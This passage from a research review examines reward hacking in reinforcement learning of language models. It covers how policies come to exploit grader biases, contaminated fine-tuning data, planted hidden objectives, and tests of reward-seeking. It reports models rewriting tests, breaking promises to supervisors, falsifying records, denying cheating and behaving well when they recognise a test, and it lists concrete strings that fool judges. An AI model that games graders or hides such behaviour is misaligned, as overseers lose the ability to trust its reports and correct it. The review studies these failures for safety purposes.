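Most of the exploits spread fast after onset. In five of the six runs, the feature became at least 40% more frequent within 100 steps. The exception was the three-part format, which took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of answers. When the researchers asked the untrained policy for each feature 300 times, it produced the favored words every time, the warm closing 99% of the time and self-praise 95% of the time, but the format only 66% of the time. The policy earns the bonus less reliably for a feature it often gets wrong, which may slow the feature's spread, but one slow run isn't enough to establish that.

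With a larger bonus, the onset came earlier for the favored words in medical answers, at step 133 with a bonus of 0.3, step 91 with 0.5 and step 70 with 1.0. But use of the format grew at the same slow pace with all three bonuses. This may be partly because GRPO divides each answer's distance from the group's mean reward by the group's spread. If only the bonus separates the answers in a group, doubling it doubles both the distance and the spread, so the advantage stays the same.

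### How rare a favored habit can be

A simpler experiment isolates the effect of starting frequency. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes training runs in which a 1-billion-parameter Llama model wrote stories about an ancient forest and earned a hidden reward for using a particular word, which was different in each run. "Forgotten" appeared in 7.8% of stories at the start and in half of them after 11 steps. "Midnight" started at 1.6% and took 18 steps to reach half, and "copper" started at 0.31% and took 45. "Tuesday", which has no natural place in such a story, started at 0.16% and had reached 47.7% when the run ended at step 100.

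The reward here did not use a judge that could misread the word, so the word's starting frequency was the main thing that varied. Above about 1%, halving the frequency delayed learning by only three to five steps. Below that, the delay grew much longer, because the policy first had to produce the word by chance. Each step used 128 stories, so at 0.16% the word "Tuesday" appeared in about one step out of five, and the other steps could not reinforce it.

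Prime Intellect concludes that no frequency is low enough to be safe and that rare exploits only take longer to appear. The experiment supports this down to a frequency of about one answer in 600. Frequencies that low are rough estimates, because all the published percentages are consistent with a sample of 640 stories, in which "Tuesday" would have appeared once and "copper" twice. A delay can also be enough protection if the run ends before the exploit appears.

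### Multiplying propensity by the false-positive rate

Real judges accept some patterns more often than others, so frequency alone doesn't determine which exploit comes first. Lyu and colleagues multiply a pattern's propensity by the judge's false-positive rate for it and call the result the pattern's exposure. Multiplying exposure by the number of answers in a training step gives the expected number of rewarded exploits per step at the start of training.

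In one of their runs the policy wrote 256 answers per step. Before training, 2.13% of its answers consisted of a claim of authority, along the lines of "After analyzing this problem with my advanced algorithms, the answer is correct." The judge, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, accepted that sentence on 61% of problems:

256 × 0.0213 × 0.61 = 3.3 rewarded answers per step

The same judge was more easily fooled by another pattern, an assertion that the answer is correct and that unnamed theorems prove it. It accepted this on 90% of problems, but the policy wrote it only 0.59% of the time:

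256 × 0.0059 × 0.90 = 1.4 rewarded answers per step

An audit of the judge alone would have rated the second pattern as more dangerous, but the policy exploited the claim of authority, starting at step 60. A bias map drawn from a grader's activations also describes only the grader, so it could supply at most one of the two factors.

The calculation also roughly predicts when an exploit will take hold. If this happens after the exploit has been rewarded a fixed number of times, doubling its exposure should halve the wait. In the main experiment, the first exploits had accumulated between 234 and 804 rewarded answers before their onset, and the onset step was close to 280 divided by the exposure per step. For the claim of authority, this rule gives a step in the low eighties, but the researchers' 90% window for that run was wide, from step 44 to step 153.

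### The main experiment

The false-positive rates came from the test described earlier, in which Lyu and colleagues tried 14 patterns on seven judges. Besides "{" and "Thought process:", the patterns included random characters, fake system notices and bare claims of correctness. The policy was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, trained for 300 steps with GRPO and no KL penalty.

This policy almost never produces these patterns on its own. Only 19 of its 174,760 sampled answers fit any of the 14 patterns. Even if a judge accepted every one of them, the policy would earn fewer than 0.03 rewards per step this way. The researchers therefore raised the propensities by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 examples, most of them its own correct answers and the rest answers that fit the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and these shares were rotated across three versions of the policy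 so that every pattern had each share once. A pattern's share was therefore unrelated to how readily a judge accepted it, which let the researchers separate the effect of propensity from the effect of the judge's acceptance.

They counted an exploit as established when wrong answers of that pattern, accepted by the judge, rose by at least five percentage points and stayed there for two consecutive checks. Of the 36 main runs, 12 reached that point. These are the predictions that each measure would have made for the 12:

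| Measure taken before training | First exploit ranked highest |
|---|---|
| exposure | 12 of 12 |
| false-positive rate alone | 6 of 12 |
| propensity alone | 2 of 12 |

In five of the 12 runs, the first exploit had neither the highest false-positive rate nor the highest propensity. Three of the seven judges were not used to develop the method, and in all five of their runs that had an exploit, the first exploit had the highest exposure.

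The false-positive rate does better on the broader question of which patterns the policy exploits at all. The probability that a randomly chosen exploited pattern ranks above a randomly chosen unexploited one was 0.974 when patterns were ranked by exposure and 0.937 when they were ranked by false-positive rate. Ranking by the judge's ordinary accuracy gave 0.379, worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing, because the more accurate judges were often easier to exploit.

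Propensity predicted poorly which bias the policy found first, partly because of the experiment's design. The doses differed by a factor of 13, while the false-positive rates ranged from zero to 90%. In an ordinary policy, one habit may be thousands of times more common than another, and propensity would then probably determine more often which bias is found first.

No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 per step took hold in the main runs. On hard problems, the policy learned an exploit in 12 of the 13 runs where at least one pattern reached that level, and in none of the eight runs where every pattern stayed below it. Lower exposures are not always safe, however. In the Prime Intellect experiment, which used a learning rate 100 times higher, "Tuesday" started at about 0.2 rewarded answers per step and still appeared in nearly half the stories within 100 steps. A longer run would also give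 weaker exploits more time to take hold. By the rule of 280 divided by exposure, the untouched policy's 0.03 rewards per step would take roughly 10,000 steps to matter, but this estimate extrapolates far beyond the data behind the rule.

### Tests in which the two factors disagree

Seeding 14 patterns at once meant that about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples were junk. Lyu and colleagues therefore ran six more experiments with only two patterns each, at 3% to 3.8% of the examples in total. They chose pairs in which one pattern was more common and the other more acceptable to the judge, and they recorded their predictions before training. This table shows one run for each of the three pairs:

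| Judge | Pattern | Propensity | False-positive rate | Exposure per step | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | claim of authority | 2.13% | 61% | 3.3 | first, step 60 |
| | unproved assertion | 0.59% | 90% | 1.4 | never |
| Qwen2.5-7B | "{" | 2.46% | 69% | 4.3 | first, step 40 |
| | "Thought process:" | 0.66% | 86% | 1.5 | later, step 50 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | unproved assertion | 1.40% | 90% | 3.2 | first, step 60 |
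| | fake system notice | 1.87% | 30% | 1.4 | never |

In all six runs, the pattern with the higher exposure took hold first and within the predicted window, though early, at 62–73% of the predicted step. The policy wrote the patterns more often as training went on, so rewards accumulated faster than they would have at the starting rate.

These runs show that neither propensity nor the false-positive rate is enough on its own to predict which bias a policy exploits first. They are weaker evidence about close contests, because the researchers trained only when the leading exposure was at least 1.3 times the next. They also don't show that a plain product of the two factors is the best formula, because giving propensity anywhere from about half to 1.7 times the weight of the false-positive rate would have ranked every first exploit correctly in the 12 main runs with an exploit.

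In four further runs, the researchers simulated a patch by repeating earlier runs with a fixed rule that blocked one pattern. They again wrote down their predictions first. In two runs, they blocked the pattern that the judge accepted most often. The winner stayed the same, because the policy had been heading for a different pattern from the one they blocked. In the other two runs, they blocked the earlier winner. The pattern with the next-highest exposure replaced it in one run, as predicted, but in the other the pattern that ranked third took hold. Exposure therefore predicted the winner correctly in three of the four runs, while the false-positive rate alone was wrong in all four. Blocking the earlier winner delayed the first exploit by only 10 steps in one run and 20 in the other.

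The failed prediction exposes a gap in the formula. Exposure had favored the fake system notice, which the judge accepted 30% of the time. But the judge also accepted 26% of the policy's ordinary answers, so writing a fake notice barely improved the odds of a reward. What moves the policy is the difference between the two rates. Lyu and colleagues tried a refined score that uses it:

expected advantage = propensity × (f − q) ÷ √(q(1 − q))

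Here f is the pattern's false-positive rate and q is the share of the starting policy's answers that the judge accepts. The refined score correctly ranked the fake notice lower, but it put the unproved assertion first and so also failed to predict the winning pattern. Across the four main judges, it separated exploited from unexploited patterns slightly better than exposure did (0.993 against 0.974).

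### Why the exploits needed hard problems

The refinement matters most on easy problems. The researchers had the untrained policy try each problem eight times. They classed a problem as hard if the policy solved it once or twice, and easy if it solved it five to seven times. They then compared twelve pairs of runs, where the two runs in each pair differed only in which set they used. The policy learned an exploit in seven of the runs on hard problems and in none of the runs on easy ones. Some patterns on easy problems had exposures as high as 9.4, but the policy still didn't learn to exploit them.

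The judges accepted the seeded patterns at the same rate, 14.7%, on easy and hard problems. But an accepted exploit gets a larger advantage when few other answers pass, as the GRPO calculation showed earlier, and here the advantage was about 2.6 times as large on hard problems. The two sets differed in source as well as difficulty, however.

Harder tasks can also make a model more likely to try an exploit. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), five models played Wordle, the Tower of Hanoi and a sliding-tile puzzle with loopholes planted in the games. Most of the models used the loopholes more often at higher difficulty levels, with no further training. A policy may therefore try an exploit more often on a hard task, as well as getting a larger reward for each attempt.

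Easy tasks are safe only under an accept-or-reject grader. Prime Intellect ran another set of experiments in which the Llama model wrote short texts under rules such as "no commas" and earned a separate hidden bonus for the word "silver". It varied how the rules counted toward the reward:

| Reward for following the rules | Steps until half the answers contained "silver" |
|---|---|
| almost unreachable (every rule must hold) | 38 |
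| already at its maximum (only the easiest rule counts) | 47 |
| already at its maximum (any one rule is enough) | 51 |
| improvable (average over all nine rules) | 58 |
| improvable (average over seven rules) | 77 |

The exploit spread fastest when the model could not improve on the real task, either because the task was too hard or because there was nothing left to gain. If a judge only accepts or rejects answers, an exploit gains nothing on a solved task, since an honest answer already gets full marks. Adding a bonus to that score lets an exploit beat even a perfect honest answer. If every answer in a group of eight follows the rules and one of them also says "silver", only that answer has a positive advantage, and its advantage is 2.47 however small the bonus is.

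Judges that score open-ended answers on a scale resemble the bonus case. A policy that can no longer improve on the rubric's criteria may still gain from length or self-praise, unless its score is already at the top of the scale. However, the gaps between the five rewards are fairly small, and Prime Intellect doesn't report repeated runs.

### Later takeovers

A policy can replace the first exploit it finds with another. In four of the six two-pattern runs, the more common pattern took hold first, although the judge accepted the other one more often. In three of those four runs, the other pattern took hold 10, 20 and 130 steps later and had replaced the first by step 300. The later pattern's exposure before training had been only 0.9 to 1.5.

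The group average explains the reversal. At the start of a run, the judge accepts about a fifth of the answers, so patterns accepted 60% or 90% of the time are both well above average, and the more common one accumulates reward faster. If the policy later writes "{" almost every time, the average acceptance rate in each group rises to about 69%, because the Qwen2.5-7B judge accepts "{" on 69% of problems. An answer containing "Thought process:", which is accepted 86% of the time, is still above average. But a pattern accepted 50% of the time, which would have been above average at the start, is now below it, so training suppresses it.

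In all six runs where a later exploit appeared, the judge accepted it more often than the one before it. But a later exploit can take over only if the policy still writes it occasionally. In one run, the unproved assertion had a false-positive rate of 90%, compared with 61% for the exploit that won, but the policy had stopped using it before it could take over. Exposure therefore helps predict the first exploit, while the false-positive rate becomes more informative about which exploit a long run will end with.

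These results cover only one small policy, problems with whole-number answers, and patterns that other researchers had already published. A larger policy may find exploits outside the list, and no audit can calculate the exposure of a pattern that nobody has thought of. The artificial seeding is the other main limit, because the 12 successful predictions share just three fine-tuned starting policies, and a policy that has learned an exact string from examples may behave differently from one that gradually develops a less specific habit such as padding.

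### When hacking comes to dominate

Other work seems to contradict the importance of propensity. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) studied Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters that learned to solve programming problems. In most runs, the prompt mentioned a test function, run_tests(), without showing it, and a model could earn full reward by writing its own version that always passed. In other runs, a model could hard-code the answers to the examples in the prompt. These loopholes are in test programs, so they are closer to tampering than to grader bias, but the training dynamics are comparable.

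Deng and colleagues define onset as the first step at which half the sampled answers exploit the loophole. They found that a policy's initial hacking rate did not determine its onset. A policy that hacked more often before training could reach onset much later than one that rarely hacked. The same starting policy also had very different onsets when they changed the order of the prompts, the number of answers per prompt or the learning rate. Onset varied from run to run even with identical settings.

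They therefore built a simulator that replaces the network with three probabilities for each prompt: that the policy answers correctly, that it hacks, and that it does something else. At each step, the simulator draws answers from these probabilities and computes their advantages roughly as GRPO would. It then adjusts the probabilities for every prompt, because success with a hack on one problem can encourage hacking on others. The researchers estimated the strength of these influences from ten real runs of the 0.6-billion-parameter model. To predict a new run, they measured the starting policy's three probabilities on each prompt and ran the simulator 100 times.

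On eight unseen training set-ups for the larger model, the simulator's median onset was off by 11.3% on average. Using the median of five real runs to predict five others from the same set-up gave an average error of 23.5%. The simulator also ranked the set-ups well, with a rank correlation of 0.85. Both methods had an error of exactly zero on one set-up, which suggests that hacking never reached one half there and that every run received the same default value. Without that set-up, the simulator's average error would be 12.9%, still well below that of the real runs.

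The method saves compute when there are many options to compare. The ten small runs took about 133 GPU-hours, less than three runs of the larger model. Deng and colleagues used the simulator to choose four prompt orders from a larger collection. When they trained with these, hacking became dominant 96.6% later on average than with four standard orders. Putting easy problems first, a common choice, made hacking start early. Deng and colleagues suggest that this leaves the hard problems for late in training, when few correct answers compete with the exploit. Sampling more answers per prompt also sped up hacking, as one would expect if each extra answer is another chance to find the exploit.

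The two sets of results are compatible because they measure different things. Exposure compares patterns within one run. The patterns share a policy, judge, prompts and learning rate, so anything that speeds up or slows down the whole run leaves their order mostly unchanged. Deng and colleagues compare runs that differ in those respects, with a single loophole in each. Their threshold, a share of one half, also comes much later than a rise of five percentage points. The smaller rise shows that an exploit has started, while reaching one half depends on how the exploit then spreads from prompt to prompt and how well honest solutions persist.

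When the training set-up stays fixed, starting rates help predict timing, as the "copper" and "midnight" runs and the dated predictions of Lyu and colleagues show. If the set-up changes, a developer needs a model of the whole run. But the simulator can only be fitted after somebody has seen the exploit in smaller runs and written a detector for it.

### Habits copied from fine-tuning data

A policy's propensities come largely from its earlier training, and a small number of bad examples can raise them. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, showed this with an arithmetic game in which the policy must combine given numbers to reach a target. The policy receives one file for its solution and another with the test. It can solve the puzzle, or cheat by changing the numbers in the first file or rewriting the test in the second.

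Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models directly with reinforcement learning, and only two learned to cheat. For the other six, they added a common preparatory stage, fine-tuning on solutions by a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini. They kept only the 15,599 solutions that passed the test, but about 1.2% of these were cheats, because o4-mini had sometimes cheated when it couldn't find an answer.

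After fine-tuning, the models still almost never cheated, but within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, several had begun to exploit the test. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B reached cheating rates of 80–90% during training and over 96% in the final evaluation. When the researchers removed the cheating examples before fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B and repeated the same reinforcement learning, cheating stayed near zero and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles.

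The examples may also have determined the form of the exploit. Qwen2.5-7B, which had seen o4-mini's cheats, almost always rewrote the test so that it passed, while Qwen2.5-3B, which started cheating without examples, always changed the target to a number it could reach. The two models also differ in size, so this comparison is only suggestive.

Llama-3.1-8B barely cheated despite the contamination, and the cheating rates of two smaller models stayed below 20%. To test whether more contamination would matter, Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned three 3-billion-parameter models on 2,000 examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were cheats. Cheating began earlier when the share of cheats was higher. Llama-3.2-3B ended with a cheating rate of about 80% at all three shares, while Qwen2.5-3B ended at 19% with the lowest share and at roughly half with the other two.

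The researchers conclude that the share of bad examples matters, but when the dataset size is fixed, the number of bad examples rises with the share. The 1.2% in the large dataset amounted to about 187 cheats, more than the 100 in the 5% version of the small one. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether diluting the same cheats with more clean data would help.

Telling a policy not to exploit a loophole does not reliably make it less likely to do so. When Khalifa and colleagues added a strict ban on editing the tests to the prompt, Qwen2.5-7B cheated less but also stopped solving puzzles altogether. In Prime Intellect's "silver" experiment, an instruction to avoid metals and metallic colors made the exploit appear at step 41 instead of step 64, perhaps because the instruction put related words into the model's context.

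### Measuring rare propensities

Many patterns naturally occur too rarely to measure by simple sampling. If a pattern is absent from 4,000 sampled answers, its true rate could still be as high as 0.075%, and at that rate a training run with hundreds of thousands of answers would contain many examples. Still, low rates seem to offer some protection in practice. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that Qwen models were very slow to learn to exploit faulty programming tests in reinforcement learning unless the prompt asked them to look for exploits.

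In a related study, EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, tried to estimate the rates of rare exploits. It fine-tuned a copy of the model to produce exploits, took the opening words of the copy's reasoning and let the original model continue from there. It then counted the resulting exploits, giving less weight to those whose openings the original model was less likely to write. Early in training, these estimates were too low by a factor of several hundred to 100,000. The method missed most early exploits because they followed ordinary reasoning that didn't mention cheating.

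The trend in the estimates was more useful. Using only the first few checkpoints, it perfectly separated the six cases where an exploit type later exceeded 10% of answers from the ten where it did not. But EleutherAI used fine-tuning on exploits instead of reinforcement learning, and most of the ten negative cases were models trained on unrelated data, so the test was easy.

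## Policies that reason about what the grader rewards

The exposure calculation describes a policy that finds an exploit by chance. A policy can also find one by using information about the grader. Its earlier training data may have mentioned that graders favour long answers, or the prompt may contain clues about how the answer will be marked. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) gives an example from a checkpoint (a copy saved partway through training) of OpenAI's o3 model. A user asked for an odd number, but metadata in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even ones. The model reasoned about the grader and disregarded the user's request.

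### A model taught about reward-model biases

Researchers at Anthropic built a policy of this kind to practise detecting one. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) invented 52 reward model biases and attributed them to a fictional Oxford study. In the fictional study, reward models favour recipes that contain chocolate, even where it doesn't belong, and penalize advice to see a doctor. The researchers then trained Claude 3.5 Haiku in three stages.

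They began with 522,670 invented documents, such as paper abstracts, company memos and chat logs, that described the biases and stressed that users did not share these preferences. On multiple-choice questions about the material, the average probability the model assigned to the right answer rose from 42% to 90%.

The researchers next fine-tuned the model on about 74,000 example answers, more than half of which exploited at least one of 47 biases. To produce these answers, they had told the model to maximize its reward-model score and to plan each answer in private notes. They then deleted the instruction and the notes, and removed every example in which any of the other five biases could have applied.

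The last stage was 100 steps of reinforcement learning. The reward paid for using the 47 biases, heavily penalized any mention of reward-model biases, and paid nothing for the five held-out ones. These are the shares of answers that used a bias, among the answers where it could have applied:

| Stage | 47 trained biases | 5 held-out biases |
|---|---|---|
| before training | 23% | 17% |
| after the documents | 21% | 20% |
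| after fine-tuning | 33% | 34% |
| after reinforcement learning | 37% | 45% |

Use of the held-out biases more than doubled, although the policy saw no examples of them and was not rewarded for using them. They may have overtaken the trained ones because they are easier to apply. One, for example, only requires a colour word in Spanish answers. Five biases are also a small sample, but Marks and colleagues got similar results when they divided the list in two other ways.

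The documents were necessary for most of this effect, since the model exploited biases much less when the researchers skipped them and kept the later stages. Whether the documents would have been enough without the later stages depends on the marker placed before each one, which made the model less likely to bring up the material in ordinary conversation. In a version without the marker, exploitation rose as soon as the model had trained on the documents.

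The finished model also acted on reward-model biases described in its prompt. Marks and colleagues gave it several news articles, one of which reported that reward models favour blocks of code, and asked about a different article. The model sometimes put its answer in a needless code block, and did so more often than when the article attributed a bias to other judges, such as mathematicians or academic reviewers. General suggestibility therefore doesn't fully explain the effect. The original model showed almost no such difference.

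The experiment shows that rewarding some exploits can lead a model to use others because of what it has learned about graders, but not how often this happens in ordinary training. The fine-tuning examples came from a model instructed to maximize its score, and the training rewarded the biases directly. The researchers left out a real reward model because real ones penalized these answers.

In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with Llama 3.3 70B. They replaced the last two stages with direct preference optimization on pairs of high- and low-reward answers, and exploitation again spread to held-out biases. Fine-tuning on the high-reward answers alone did not have this effect, which suggests that the model has to learn from the contrast between high- and low-reward answers. But in the original study,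 fine-tuning alone raised the rate of exploiting held-out biases from 20% to 34%, so the contrast can't always be necessary.

### Measuring reward-seeking

Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research, wanted to know whether ordinary reinforcement learning produces something similar. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. A policy can hack without seeking reward, for example if it has learned to skip difficult tests as a fixed habit and has no representation of a grader. If the grader rewards what the developers want, a policy can also seek reward without hacking, and its behaviour then looks the same as that of a policy that follows the developers' intentions.

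To tell the two apart, the researchers change the model's beliefs so that the grader and someone else prefer different things. In Python, for example, a programmer can build a list with a compact expression called a comprehension or with an explicit loop. The researchers fine-tune one copy of a model on invented documents in which graders reward comprehensions and users prefer loops, and another copy on documents with the preferences swapped. Both copies then solve the same programming tasks. If the first copy uses comprehensions in 80% of its programs and the second in 50%, the gap is 30 percentage points, which means that the model favours what graders reward. A negative gap would mean that it favours what users prefer.

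The documents need to describe both parties' preferences. In early trials they described only one party's, and models tended to infer that everyone else shared it, so a model that switched to comprehensions might have been trying to please the user. The researchers also avoided stating the preferences in the prompt, because a capable model may not believe them or may recognize that it is being tested.

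The method identified the right party in most cases when tested on three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one trained to please graders, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. However, on three of four sets of tasks, the version trained to please users still slightly favoured the grader. The original model already did so, and the training to please users was the least successful of the three. Changes in the gap are therefore more trustworthy than its absolute size.

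The main experiment used four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run that trained o3 for capability, without safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew between the earliest and the latest checkpoint, whether the other party was users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. Gaps between pairs of these other parties changed comparatively little. This is evidence against the idea that later checkpoints simply learned the documents better, because that should have widened all the gaps. The gap in the grader's favour clearly grew on short Python problems, but results were mixed on a set of longer programming exercises.

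A further test replaced coding style with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, but could complete its task only by using it. One set of documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and a leadership that demanded honesty. The other set reversed the two. These are the shares of about 300 runs in which the model broke its promise:

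| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The 87% is close to the late checkpoint's rate before it had seen any documents, so the documents did not teach it to break promises. The information that the grader rewards honesty did change its behaviour. It then kept its promises, even though the same documents described a leadership that wanted the task finished. A second test, in which the model could falsify records sent to a regulator, gave a similar pattern.

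Training on exploits also increased reward-seeking. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two models on programming tasks until they learned to edit the test files. When the models chose between comprehensions and loops, the average gap in the grader's favour was 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the hacking version. For Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 to 15. The documents never mentioned the models' exploits, so a policy that first finds an exploit by chance may become more responsive to other information about graders.

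All of this evidence on o3 comes from one training run, mostly on short programming tasks, and the checkpoints had not gone through the safety training that a released model receives. The graders' preferences were also planted, so the experiments show that a policy will act on information about what a grader prefers, but not that it can work out a real grader's bias, such as a preference for long answers, by reasoning alone. Some policies look for this information themselves. In one published transcript, a model found a hidden grading script and added an unrelated pattern to its code because the script checked for it.

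### Two readings of falling cheating rates

In December 2026 the AI safety company Gray Swan published a ranking of models by how often they cheat. Its test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of cases and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. The test covers tampering and overstepping permissions as well as fooling a scorer, so it is broader than a test of grader bias. The technology site TechRadar covered the results under the line "The end of reward hacking?" in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026).

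The ranking compares companies at one moment, so it does not show a fall over time. Better evidence of a fall comes from OpenAI, which simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks and found that GPT-6 Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute had tested five older models on cybersecurity tasks. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) reports that their cheating rates ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. The drop from 14.1% to 0.8% is not a trend, because the institute used different tasks and a different definition of cheating.

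The lower rates may mean that the newest models have better aims. OpenAI attributes Astra's improvement to changes throughout training, from the pretraining data to the grading of answers during reinforcement learning. Better grading would leave a policy with fewer exploits to learn, and learning exploits seems to increase reward-seeking.

The models may instead have become better at predicting what a grader will reward. Tests for cheating are also graded, so a policy that recognizes one can score well by behaving. Højmark and colleagues show GPT-5.5 treating a conflict between a grader and a user as a test, then writing the code in the user's style. Another model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that. The researchers hand-picked these transcripts, so we can't tell from them how common such reasoning is. But OpenAI also acknowledges that models' awareness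 of being evaluated limits what it can conclude from its own alignment results.

Both readings predict low cheating rates, so even lower rates on the same kind of test would not show which is right, but a contrastive test could. Suppose researchers taught one copy of a new model that graders reward cheating while its developers forbid it, and taught another copy the reverse. If the model has better aims, the first copy should still rarely cheat. If it is only better at guessing, the first copy should cheat much more than the second. Running the test on successive models would be more informative, because falling cheating rates with a steady or growing gap between the copies would point to better guessing. A gap near zero would be harder to interpret, because Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents many times before the method worked, and they warn that a more capable model might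 notice the planted beliefs.

Evidence from inside the model could help too. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on Claude Fable 5, in which suppressing the model's internal representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its training reward. If the same intervention made a well-behaved model cheat, its good behaviour would seem to depend on the grader. It would also help to check records of unmonitored everyday use, provided the model had no sign that anyone would check.

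The model's own account is much weaker evidence. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the models the UK institute tested would not admit to cheating when asked. In the Anthropic experiment, the final stage of training reduced how often the model discussed reward-model biases under hostile questioning, from 39% of answers to 3%, while its exploitation of those biases increased. Written reasoning is also incomplete. On tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints mentioned the grader in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at it in 39–42%.

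### Forecasts from starting frequencies

A forecast based on exposure would have failed for the five held-out biases in the Anthropic experiment. Using them earned no reward, so their exposure was zero, but reinforcement learning still raised their use from 34% to 45%. The forecast would have failed because the exposure formula treats each pattern separately, and this model had learned something that connected them.

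The starting frequency can also go out of date during a run. Suppose a policy that almost never writes an exploit at the start infers that its judge accepts bare claims of correctness, and begins to write them in 5% of its answers. With 256 answers per step and a judge that accepts 60% of such claims, the policy earns about 7.7 rewards per step from the exploit. Dividing 280 by this exposure, as in the earlier rule, puts the onset about 36 steps later. The formula may still work from that point, but only if the developer measures the frequency again.

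Measuring repeatedly during training is therefore safer than auditing once at the start, and the measurements should use prompts with the same clues about grading that the policy will see in training. Højmark and colleagues also suggest tracking the grader gap, since a sudden rise might give early warning of hacking, but they have not tested this. If a policy has accurate information about its grader, the grader's false-positive rates should predict the first exploit better than the policy's old habits do, because the policy can go straight to the pattern that earns the most reward.

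Training documents about reward hacking can change how often a model hacks at the start of reinforcement learning. In preliminary experiments reported in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues found that documents that discussed reward hacking without demonstrating it could either increase or decrease how often a model hacked. A published list of a grader's biases could have the same effect if it entered a later policy's training data.

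## Locating biases inside the grader

Most of the tests described so far change an answer and compare the grader's scores. A developer who has the grader's weights can also examine its activations, the numbers it computes while processing an answer. If a biasing feature shifts those numbers consistently, the shift defines a bias direction. A bias map lists one grader's bias directions and the effect of each on the grader's scores.

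### How to find a bias direction

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and processes them in a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for every token. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, has 32 layers, each of which produces 4,096 numbers per token. Such a list can be treated as a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions, and a biasing feature moves the point. Finding the direction of the movement takes four steps:

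1. Write pairs of answers that differ only in the feature, such as the same answer with and without a closing note that it "has been carefully revised".
2. Give each answer to the grader and record the activations at the last token before the score, when the grader has read everything and is about to give a number.
3. Subtract the activations for the plain answer from those for the answer with the note. Whatever the two answers share, such as their topic and facts, largely cancels out.
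4. Combine the differences from many pairs into one direction and scale it to length 1.

Suppose a model had only three activations per token, with values (2, 1, 0) for a plain answer and (2.3, 1, −0.4) for the answer with the note. The difference is (0.3, 0, −0.4), and dividing it by its length, 0.5, gives the direction (0.6, 0, −0.8). Multiplying each of an answer's activations by the corresponding number in the direction and adding the results gives the answer's position along that direction, which is 1.2 for the plain answer and 1.7 for the one with the note.

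The simplest way to combine many differences is to average them. Another way is to train a linear classifier to tell the two groups of activations apart and use its weights as the direction. The classifier gives little weight to numbers that vary a lot for other reasons, so its direction can differ from the average difference.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, used both approaches to study biased judges. They kept only pairs in which the feature moved the score by at least two points on a ten-point scale, because a feature that doesn't change the score hasn't biased the judge. They then compared the directions found by three averaging methods and three classifiers, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and close to 0 for two random directions in a space this large. Similarity was at least 0.91 within each group of methods but only 0.55–0.65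 between the groups. The two approaches find related directions, and neither is obviously the right one.

### How the judges reacted to seven kinds of cue

Xu and colleagues took 500 questions from each of nine benchmarks, which covered subjects such as mathematics, medicine and social reasoning, and collected answers from six models. For each answer they made a favourable and an unfavourable version of seven cues. Seven judges marked the answers from 1 to 10, under a prompt that reserved marks of 7 and above for exceptional work. These are the average changes in the marks of Llama-3.1-8B, which gave the original answers 5.84:

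| Favourable cue | Change | Unfavourable cue | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| claim of careful revision | +0.77 | "raw AI output", unreviewed | −0.57 |
| neutral, scholarly wording | +0.17 | emotional wording | −0.07 |
| slightly longer text | +0.16 | shorter text | −0.60 |
| academic citation | +0.02 | "citation needed" marks | −0.79 |
| label "GPT-4" | +0.01 | label "GPT-2" | −0.38 |
| author from a well-regarded group | −0.19 | author "a known extremist" | −0.94 |
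| good ratings from past reviewers | −0.46 | poor ratings from past reviewers | −1.56 |

The judges responded more strongly to unfavourable cues than to favourable ones. Unfavourable cues lowered every judge's average mark, by between 0.36 points for GPT-4.1 and 0.94 for Qwen3-14B. Of the favourable cues, only the claim of careful revision clearly raised Llama's marks, and two others lowered marks instead. Even without those two, favourable cues raised the judges' average marks by only 0.02 to 0.24 points. The strict prompt left plenty of room for higher marks, so a ceiling on the scale doesn't explain the difference.

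The claim of careful revision may matter more for training than the larger penalties, because a policy can add this self-praise to any answer but gains nothing by attributing its work to an extremist. But a policy's answers already vary in length, so under GRPO a penalty for short answers pushes it towards longer ones, just as a bonus for long answers would.

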